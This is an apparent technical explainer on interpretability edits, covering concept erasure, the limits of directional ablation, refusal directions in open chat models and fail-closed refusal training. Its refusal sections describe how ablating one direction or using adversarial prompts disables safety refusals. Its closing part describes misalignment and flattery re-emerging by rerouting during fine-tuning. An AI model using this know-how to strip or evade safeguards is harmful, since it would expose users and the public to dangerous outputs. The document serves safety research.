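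## What an intervention on one direction does and does not show

Suppose the company with the ransomware model searches for other circuits and finds none. Its original result was that the model stopped writing ransomware when the company removed direction r. That result still doesn't show that the model no longer has the information r carried, or that it normally uses r to write ransomware.

### Concepts spread over many directions

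Networks often distribute a concept over many components or directions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked in GPT-2 small for the signal that records which name comes first in the "Mary" task. They searched each attention head in layer 8 for a direction that would switch the model's answer when they replaced its value with the one from a prompt with the names in the other order. No single head had one. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, which earlier work had identified as sources of the signal, together switched the answer for fewer than 20% of prompts. A direction in the combined output of all the layer's heads switched it for about 48%.

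Suppose a model marks ransomware requests along ten perpendicular directions, with an average projection of 1 on each for ransomware and −1 for everything else. Ablating one direction leaves 90% of the signal, measured as the sum of the projections. If the projections vary independently and normally around their averages with a standard deviation of 2, a classifier that adds up all ten is right 94.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for one that adds up the remaining nine.

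Ablating a better direction would have removed far more. The line from one class average to the other points equally along all ten directions. Ablating its direction, (1, 1, …, 1)/√10, makes the two averages coincide, so the sum of the ten projections no longer helps to tell the classes apart. Even when a concept occupies many directions, ablating a single direction may therefore remove its linear trace, provided that researchers find the right one.

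### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method that looks for such directions one after another:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

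They tested it on word embeddings, vectors that represent words, using 7,500 words with a strong male association and 7,500 with a strong female one. At first, a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. Choosing directions by hand worked much less well. Removing ten differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" left a linear classifier with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after removing ten learned directions.

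The number of rounds in Ravfogel and colleagues' iterative method partly reflects how the method works, so it does not by itself establish their conclusion that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Suppose two class averages differ by (1, 1), and the second coordinate is so noisy that the classifier relies almost entirely on the first. Removing the first coordinate leaves a difference of (0, 1) for the next classifier to find. Removing the direction (1, 1) would have eliminated the difference in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing the direction between the class averages with a single projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method.

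### What linear erasure guarantees

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when a concept is out of reach of linear predictors. For the activations at one layer, they proved that these conditions are equivalent:

- The average activation is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the concept.
- No linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy.

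The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class average. With a convex loss, replacing every activation with its class average therefore never raises the expected loss. If all class averages are equal, this replacement makes the predictor give the same output for every input, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant one.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that achieves this while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a yes-or-no concept, it becomes

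x′ = x − [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / (Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ)] Δ

where Δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit moves each activation along Δ only. How far depends on the term in brackets, in which Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to coordinates that vary little. In an experiment with 18 parts of speech in BERT, an early Google language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common class.

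*MidSteer* (2026) proves that the formula reduces to directional ablation along Δ, the difference between the class averages, if the activations have zero mean and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. Directional ablation therefore provides the linear guarantee only at a layer where r is parallel to Δ. The company removes the same r at every layer, but Δ may point in a different direction at each one, and a linear trace of the concept remains wherever Δ is not parallel to r.

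### What linear erasure leaves behind

Even a perfect linear erasure leaves any information that does not affect the class averages. Suppose the activations (h₁, h₂) for ransomware requests are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and those for other requests are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), equally often. Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. The next layer can still compute ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−h₁ − h₂), which is 2 for every ransomware request and 0 for every other request, so a linear classifier can then separate the two classes perfectly.

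*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2, a vision model, to erase what kind of background an image had. The ROC-AUC of a newly fitted linear probe fell to 0.59, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes worked again. The activations for different backgrounds had the same average but varied in different directions, and the next ReLU layer turned that difference back into a linear one. This nonlinear code became stronger when the model trained under a repeatedly refitted linear erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues had already found such traces in word embeddings, where a small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of linear erasure.

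The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for linear detectors. In the earlier example, an alarm that goes off when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1 catches half of the ransomware requests and raises no false alarms. This is possible because the guarantee covers only convex losses, and the number of wrong answers is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that linear scores can still help rank examples by class when the class averages are equal.

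Two classes can also have the same average over all data but different averages within groups. Suppose ransomware raises a projection by 1 in requests for Windows software and lowers it by 1 in requests for Linux software. If there are equal numbers of Windows and Linux requests, ransomware and ordinary code have the same overall average, so an eraser fitted to all requests removes nothing, even though a linear probe could tell them apart within either group.

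This kind of gap can affect behaviour. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a linear classifier then used to predict each person's profession. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 before the erasure to 0.084 after it, but rose again to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased representations.

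### Later layers and other positions

A guarantee that a concept has been erased at one layer does not extend to the next layer. If researchers erase the concept only at the last token, later attention heads can bring it back from earlier tokens. When Garg and Beck tested a number-sequence model with corrupted inputs, its later layers moved information from several intact positions to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

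*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) measured such a return directly. A linear probe on the output of the model's first block explained 90% of the variance in one physical quantity. Erasing the quantity with LEACE reduced this to zero. Immediately after the second block's attention step, a linear probe explained 91%, almost exactly as much as in the undisturbed model. The measurement does not show whether the model rebuilt the erased representation or formed a different one, or whether it later used the quantity.

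One remedy is to erase the concept at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit the eraser for the first layer, apply it, run the next layer on the result, and only then fit the next eraser. Fitting all the erasers to the unmodified model would not work reliably, because each erasure changes the activations of the layers after it.

In one study, researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect, so the model relies on this information. Pythia-12B's error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Scrubbing such a broad concept can ruin a model. The experiments did not test how well scrubbing works for a narrow concept, such as ransomware.

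Weakening a signal is less effective than erasing it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines filters that shrink parts of an activation without setting them to zero. A new linear readout can undo the shrinkage by using larger weights. For example, if an edit divides a projection by ten, a later layer can recover the original value by multiplying it by ten.

Stronger methods also aim to block nonlinear predictors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) removed gender from word embeddings almost completely, but in its experiments the concept became harder to recover only as the method kept fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against nonlinear predictors for a representation that is independent of the concept, but a developer would have to achieve that independence through training. Belrose and colleagues conjecture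 that, unless researchers know in detail how the data arise, no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without damaging the rest of the activation. In the worst case, the network could encode the concept like an encrypted message.

### A direction that works but that the network does not use

An edit can also change a behaviour through a direction that normally plays no part in it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons take the values (x, 0, x). The output is

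y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only neuron 3 carries the input to the output. Neuron 1 also copies the input, but the output doesn't depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. Neuron 2 would affect the output, but its value is always 0, so they call it dormant.

To patch a direction v of length 1, researchers replace an activation's projection onto v with the projection from another input:

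h′ = h + (h_other · v − h · v) v

The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patched value comes from an input of 5.

| Patched direction | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone has no effect. Patching the mixed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, works as well as patching neuron 3. The difference between the two inputs along this direction comes from neuron 1, but the patch spreads it across both neurons, which raises neuron 2 from 0 to 2 and activates a pathway that no input uses.

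Directional ablation can mislead in the same way. Ablating the mixed direction changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output becomes −1 + 1 = 0. The output is 0 for every other input too. Neuron 3 still carries the input, but neuron 2 now cancels it, so the network only appears to have lost its ability to copy. The cancellation works only because neuron 1 always matches neuron 3. If the hidden values were ever (0, 0, 1), the ablation would change nothing and the output would be 1. If the company's edit worked like this, the model could pass all 500 tests and still write ransomware for a request on which the two signals differ.

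### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in the "Mary" task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. They patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders and trained the direction to make the model prefer "John", the wrong answer.

They measured success as the fractional fall in the logit difference between the right and the wrong name:

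fall = 1 − (difference after the patch / difference before it)

A positive figure means the patch worked as intended. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher one. If the figure is negative, the patch increased the logit difference in favor of the right name. For a prompt with a logit difference of 3.5, a figure of 46.7% means the difference falls to about 1.9, and a figure of −8% means it rises to about 3.8.

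| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The results for the MLP layer resemble those for the mixed direction. One direction has a large effect, yet replacing the whole layer's activation, which includes that direction, has a small effect of the opposite sign. The layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation are disconnected, meaning they cannot affect its output. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction reduced the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%.

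In the residual stream, by contrast, the learned direction kept most of its effect without the part that the name movers do not read, and patching the whole activation also switched the model's preference. Everything that passes from earlier to later layers at that position must go through the residual stream, so no signal there can bypass the patch.

Makelov and colleagues thought it unlikely that the MLP layer uses two signals that normally cancel, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. A similar mechanism may explain why researchers can change a fact a model states by editing a layer that does not seem to store it. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stores the information.

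### The reply

Wu and colleagues object to calling such effects illusions. One of their arguments is that removing the disconnected part before testing would also lead us to reject neuron 3, which the network actually uses. The direction of neuron 3, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and a part that does affect it, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so neuron 3 seems to lose 80% of its effect.

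That figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. If researchers first rescale the part to that length, the output is 5 again. Rescaling the mixed direction's readable part gives the same result because it points the same way. Both directions therefore pass the test with rescaling, while neuron 3 does worse than the mixed direction without it. This means the test cannot distinguish the two directions in the three-neuron network, although it can in principle do so in layers with many outputs.

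Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The 46.7% fall switched the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a fall of about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three components with effects this large would be enough to switch the answer.

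If researchers confirmed such an effect, Wu and colleagues would treat it as evidence of "latent causal structure" in the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the three-neuron network, since rotating the coordinates gives the mixed direction the role of neuron 3. In a real model, they argue, the equivalent rotation would mix components that have different functions. Under either description, patching the direction shows something the network can do when edited but not what it does on ordinary inputs, and a removal claim requires knowing both.

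### How training inflates a direction's effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a learned direction can have more effect than the whole activation that contains it. Let Δ now be the difference between the activations for two inputs, and let w be the gradient of the output. For small changes, patching a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

effect of d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

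The effects of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching everything. The effect of one direction can exceed that total only if the combined effect of the others is negative. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching everything has an effect of 1, but the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the perpendicular one has an effect of −0.207. If w = (0, 1), patching everything has no effect, while the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern.

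DAS usually trains a direction to make the desired answer as likely as possible, which favours such halfway directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, the learned direction had more effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, typically 1.6 to 3 times as much, depending on the model. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole state's effect, the two effects were typically within 3% of each other, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

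In six smaller models, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole state, alone or together with another part of the sentence, did not significantly change it in the intended way. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. They arose largely because the patch changed how strongly later heads attended to the edited position.

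Directions computed as a difference between averages showed little of this inflation, which is somewhat reassuring about refusal directions, since researchers usually find them this way. But the experiments covered patching in base models, and the figures may not carry over to ablation or steering in models trained to follow instructions. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a behaviour may suppress it through a route the model does not normally use and leave the original route in place. They leave open whether ordinary inputs can also activate such dormant routes.

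### Checks on an edited direction

Researchers should fit new probes to the edited activations to find out whether information survives an edit, since the old probe fails once its direction is removed. The new probes should include nonlinear ones, ones at later layers and other token positions, and ones fitted within each kind of request. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but only a behavioural test can show whether the model uses it.

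The edit also needs a control, because almost any damage can change behaviour. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares erasing a concept in BERT with random erasures of the same size. In 8 of 11 checks, the effect was specific to the concept. In one of the failures, erasing negation slightly improved average performance on an inference task across the deeper layers but lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7% at layer 6, a difference that a control at a single layer would have missed.

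Whether the model itself uses a direction is a matter for comparisons at the same location:

- Patch the whole activation. If this has no effect but the direction does, the direction probably works through a dormant pathway.
- Remove the part of the direction that later weights cannot read, then patch the rest. A large loss of effect points the same way, although the three-neuron network shows that this test can fail.
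- Measure how far the readable part varies on ordinary inputs. If it hardly varies, the model is unlikely to be using it.
- Freeze the attention weights at their normal values. If the effect disappears, the edit works by redirecting attention.

The company could run these comparisons on the original model by patching activations from harmless coding requests into ransomware requests. It should patch one position or component at a time, because replacing the residual stream at every position of a layer always produces the answer to the harmless request and so can't help locate the computation that produces the ransomware. If patching only r stops the ransomware at positions where patching the whole activation does not, the company should assume that the pathway the model normally uses to produce ransomware is still intact in the weights it plans to publish.

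## Refusal has several directions and often one point of failure

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have studied the internal directions for refusal more than those for any other safety behaviour. Redundancy is desirable in a safeguard like refusal, because a second route could keep a model safe if the first one failed. By contrast, a second route to a harmful ability, such as writing ransomware, would defeat a company's claim to have removed that ability. Researchers have found many directions that affect refusal, but removing a single one is often enough to disable it.

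### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at different layers and token positions, and kept the resulting direction that worked best. Ablating it at every layer made the models answer harmful requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

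The direction therefore passed tests of necessity and sufficiency, and Arditi and colleagues described it in those terms. They called their result an existence proof and left open what the direction represents. It may represent the harmfulness of a request, for example, rather than the decision to refuse.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeated the ablation in four models and measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests a model carries out.

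| Model | Intact | Refusal direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5% | 60.0% |

Some prompts have a similar effect without any edit to the model. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds of adversarial prompt, and on average all six reduced the refusal direction's activity, by up to 83%. In a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training, one kind reduced the direction's activity by 96%, and the model complied with 82% of harmful requests. Restoring the direction while the model ran lowered compliance to zero, but adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Real inputs can therefore disable refusal by suppressing this one direction, so the effect is not just a result of the unnatural states that ablation can create.

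### Optimised directions and cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent. They kept the model fixed and adjusted only the direction, penalising it if it failed to do any of the following:

- make the model refuse harmless requests when added
- make the model answer harmful requests when ablated
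- leave the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged when ablated

The last penalty makes the direction more specific to refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference between the averages lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. Ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4. The difference between the averages evidently included information unrelated to refusal.

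Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They trained a set of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, …, bₙ so that every mixture

d = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + cₙbₙ

would control refusal, provided that no coefficient is negative and at least one is positive. Such a region is called a concept cone. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane between them. Negative coefficients are excluded because they could make one part of the mixture work against another.

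The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and checked each cone by ablating 256 random directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams are wider.

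### How one mechanism can produce a cone

A cone contains infinitely many directions, but they may all act on one mechanism. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two coordinates, s = h₁ + h₂, exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests produce the activation (2, 2) and harmless ones produce (0, 0). The table shows the result for two possible thresholds.

| Request and intervention | s | Threshold 3 | Threshold 1 |
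|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, none | 4 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, none | 0 | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless, add 4 to either coordinate | 4 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, ablate either coordinate | 2 | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmful, ablate the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | Answers | Answers |

With a threshold of 3, steering along either coordinate can induce refusal, but ablating either one disables it. The same is true of every direction between them, because steering by 4 along any of them raises s to at least 4, and ablating any of them lowers s to 2 or less. The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though refusal depends on a single sum.

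With a threshold of 1, refusal survives ablating either coordinate but not ablating the diagonal, because that one direction contains everything that distinguishes the harmful activation from the harmless one. Someone who tested only the two coordinates would see what looks like redundancy and miss this point of failure.

### Representational independence

Perpendicular directions can depend on each other. Ablating one does not change an activation's projection onto the other at the layer where the ablation happens, but it can change that projection in later layers, which can read one direction and write along the other.

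Suppose r and v are perpendicular, and a layer adds ReLU(h · v) r to the residual stream. If an activation's projections onto r and v are 1 and 2, its projection onto r after the layer is 1 + 2 = 3. If researchers ablate v beforehand, the layer adds nothing and the projection onto r stays at 1.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed such an effect in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference between the averages, then ablated the two directions one at a time on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction made the other less present in later layers.

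They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions r and v meet it if, at every layer considered,

cos(h, r) = cos(h′, r) and cos(h, v) = cos(h″, v)

Here h is the normal activation, h′ is the activation when v is ablated throughout the network, and h″ is the activation when r is ablated the same way. The cosine similarities measure how strongly each direction is present. Because the criterion compares whole runs, it includes indirect effects through earlier layers.

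Adding a penalty for violations of these equations yielded several nearly independent directions in each model. Ablating any one of them weakened refusal more than ablating a random direction, although those found later had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together weakened refusal further, and ablating four had more effect than ablating the difference between the averages. Adversarial prompts could also suppress one of these directions, so suppressing it did not require an internal edit.

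Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal, but this does not make refusal redundant. Each ablation had an effect by itself and the effects accumulated, so the mechanisms behave more like additive contributions than parallel routes. Two inputs to an AND gate could also meet the criterion for independence, and they provide no redundancy.

The search is also poorly suited to finding parallel routes. It selects directions whose ablation alone makes the model answer harmful requests, so it would miss a direction whose loss another route could compensate for.

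### Refusals for different reasons

Models also decline harmless requests, for instance because a question is incomplete or because they lack the ability to do the task. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared such refusals with safety refusals. They assembled 11 sets of prompts and computed a direction for each set from the difference between average activations. Seven sets concerned harm, policy or harmless requests that sound harmful, and the other four concerned missing abilities or information.

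Some of these directions were nearly parallel and others nearly perpendicular. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes, but only 0.13 between those for a general safety set and for incomplete requests. Steering along any of the 11 directions still made the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues compare this to turning a single control knob.

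The comparison is less exact than the main results suggest, because the models refuse almost everything at the strengths used for those results. At a lower strength in Gemma, each direction made the model refuse at least 94% of the harmful prompts, but the share of harmless prompts it refused ranged from 47% to 100%. The wording also differed, with some directions producing refusals that stressed the model's lack of a body or personal experience and others producing warnings about harm or the law.

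The directions may have similar effects because they draw on many of the same features. For each set, Joad and colleagues ranked SAE latents by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. At layer 20 of Gemma, any two sets shared at least 767 of their top 1,000 latents.

Ablating a direction for safety refusals had a more selective effect than steering. After ablation, Gemma refused 0% to 15% of the prompts it had always refused before in the seven harm-related sets, but 34% to 45% in the other four. Llama and Qwen still refused 11% to 49% in those four sets. Their figures are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the prompts based on Gemma's refusals, so the other models may not have refused them all before ablation.

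A direction computed from all 11 sets had a broader effect. When Joad and colleagues drew the same number of prompts from each set, ablating the resulting direction eliminated an average of 35% to 46% of refusals, depending on the model. Choosing the prompts more selectively raised the average to between 51% and 79%. (The paper's summary gives 70% to 87%, which its appendix shows are the best results for each model from several ways of choosing prompts.) The different kinds of refusal therefore share a component, though not equally. In Gemma, ablating the direction from the more selectively chosen prompts eliminated 96% of refusals in the seven sets related to harm and 35% in the other four.

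Ablating the wrong direction can make refusal look robust. In Gemma, ablating a direction computed from any single set eliminated at most 14% of refusals across all 11 sets, although adding the same direction reliably induced refusal. Ablating a different direction eliminated 96% of refusals related to harm, so a developer who tested only those 11 directions might wrongly conclude that refusal had many backups.

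### Two components in Gemma 2

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) examined two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B: refusal of harmful requests, and refusal to answer questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions say. The directions separating each kind of prompt from ordinary questions were about 75° apart. The researchers then ablated the 250 SAE latents most closely associated with each kind.

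| Latents ablated | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful content | 55% | 100% |
| Questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random latents left refusal at its original level. The fall to 35% overstates how much the model's behaviour changed, because the classifier looked for typical refusal phrases. A language model that judged the same answers found that most of the lost refusals had become evasions. Only 10% of the answers after the ablation were neither a refusal nor an evasion. The experiment was also small. It used ten prompts of each kind to find the directions and at most 20 to test the ablations.

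The two components seem to handle different requests, so neither is a backup for the other. After the latents for harmful content were ablated, the latents for questions about the model did not make up for the loss. The two kinds of refusal may share more computation near the output, since ablating the latents for harmful content at layer 31 also made the model somewhat more likely to answer questions about itself.

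A direction can change the wording of a refusal without determining whether the model refuses. When Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests to questions about the model, the model still refused most of them, but the number of words and phrases about harm or safety rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced between 1.1 and 2.2.

### Backups that share a direction

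Refusal does have backups. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of SAE latents whose ablation stopped Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B from refusing requests. The groups included many latents that had been inactive on those requests, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma.

Setting a silent latent to zero has no effect in an intact model. But when Prakash and colleagues left the silent latents out of the ablation, its success rate on 861 harmful requests fell from 70% to 43% in Llama and from 33% to 12% in Gemma. Ablating the active latents must therefore have switched on some of the silent ones, which then helped the model refuse.

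A model can have these backups and still have a single point of failure. The search started from the latents whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction, so the backups it found probably write partly along that direction too. Ablating the direction at every layer would then block both the original latents and their backups. However, the latents may not all be specific to refusal. Most appeared to represent programming constructs or punctuation, and ablating them could have disrupted the models more generally.

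### Training a model to refuse without its refusal directions

Engineers call a device fail-closed if a fault leaves it in its safe state, like a vault that stays locked in a power cut. A device that unlocks is fail-open. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, because losing one direction leads to compliance. Their remedy, fail-closed alignment, trains new routes to refusal one after another:

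1. Find a direction whose ablation stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to the list of directions found so far.
3. Retrain the model to refuse harmful requests while every direction on the list is ablated, at all layers and token positions.
4. Return to step 1 and search the retrained model.

The directions on the list may overlap, so subtracting each projection separately would remove some parts twice. Let r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 0). Together the two directions span the whole plane, so ablating both should give (0, 0), but subtracting the two projections of h gives (−0.36, −0.48). Coalson and Hong avoid this by first computing perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space. With these as the columns of a matrix Q, the ablation is

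h′ = h − QQᵀh

A model could learn to refuse under ablation simply by refusing everything. The training objective therefore has two parts:

loss = −log P(refusal | harmful request, directions ablated) + λ × change on harmless requests

The second part measures how far the model's token probabilities on harmless requests have moved from the original model's, with no ablation applied. Gemma 2 2B answered only 41% of harmless requests when λ was 0, but more than 90% when λ was 1, the value used in the main experiments.

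Each round used 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 that only sounded harmful. After ten rounds, the researchers kept the version that resisted attacks best on a separate set of requests.

### Results of fail-closed training

Coalson and Hong tested five models against six kinds of adversarial prompt. They compared their method with four other defences, including DeepRefusal, which trains a model to keep refusing while a single refusal direction is ablated at randomly chosen layers and positions. The table gives average harmful compliance under attack.

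| Model | No added defence | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

Across all five models, harmful compliance averaged 1.6% with fail-closed training and 2.1% with the best of the other defences, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fail-closed training had a clearer advantage on harmless requests. Models trained this way answered an average of 88.5% of them, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% under the other defences.

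The added protection was incomplete. Gemma 2 9B still complied with 21.5% of harmful requests under one kind of attack, and Llama 3 8B complied with at least 83.5% under another, in which the attacker controls more than the prompt. In a further test on Granite 4.1 8B, a more recent model, DeepRefusal resisted attacks slightly better than fail-closed training, with average harmful compliance of 0.7% versus 1.9%. But it also refused about a third of harmless requests, while the fail-closed model refused almost none.

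### Five directions with and without redundancy

To test whether the new directions worked independently, Coalson and Hong trained a second version of Llama 3 8B. In each round they ablated only the newest direction, so the model could keep using the earlier ones. They then added each of the ten directions by itself to see whether it made the model refuse harmless requests, and ablated all ten together to see whether the model still refused harmful ones.

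| Measurement | All known directions ablated in training | Only the newest ablated in training |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that lower harmless compliance below 80% | 5 | 5 |
| Directions that lower harmless compliance below 10% | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance with all ten ablated | 1% | 97% |

Each version has five directions that can push compliance with harmless requests below 80%, but only one version still refuses harmful requests when all ten directions are ablated. In the other, compliance with harmful requests rose steadily as the researchers ablated more directions. Counting the directions that induce refusal therefore doesn't measure redundancy, and developers have to remove directions together to see whether the model still refuses.

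The 1% figure comes from a test that closely resembles the training, because the method trains the model to refuse with its known directions ablated. A harder test is to search the finished model for a new direction. When Coalson and Hong did this with the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues, ablating the new direction raised harmful compliance in Llama 3 8B to 17%. That is far below the 93% they found in the original model, but ablating one direction could still disable part of the safeguard. In Llama 2 7B and the two Gemma models, ablating a newly found direction raised compliance to at most 1.5%.

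It is also unclear what keeps Llama 3 8B refusing when all ten directions are ablated. The first five are active on harmful requests, but the last five are almost inactive. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for single directions would not detect. If so, a developer could have good evidence that refusal is redundant without knowing which features to monitor. The experiments also covered only models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, none of which was trained to reason at length before answering.

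Training under ablation can also create new routes to unwanted behaviour. In each round, gradient descent on about 10,000 examples produced another way to refuse. The firm creates similar pressure when it penalises the flattery direction in its customer-service model but rewards answers that customers like, because the model can earn those rewards by learning to flatter through a different direction.

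## Misalignment that returns by another route during fine-tuning

A published experiment closely resembles the case of the firm that penalised the flattery direction. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned a language model on data that normally make it misbehave, while penalising 20 internal features that promote the misbehaviour. This worked at first, but the misbehaviour returned as training continued, even though the penalty term stayed near zero.

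Ustaomeroglu and Qu attribute this to rerouting, in which a behaviour returns by a different route after further training under a constraint. Rerouting requires weight updates, whereas self-repair happens within a single run with fixed weights. Researchers can therefore look for self-repair by ablating parts of a finished model, but this test cannot find a route that forms only in later training.

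### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, after GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers about cars, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

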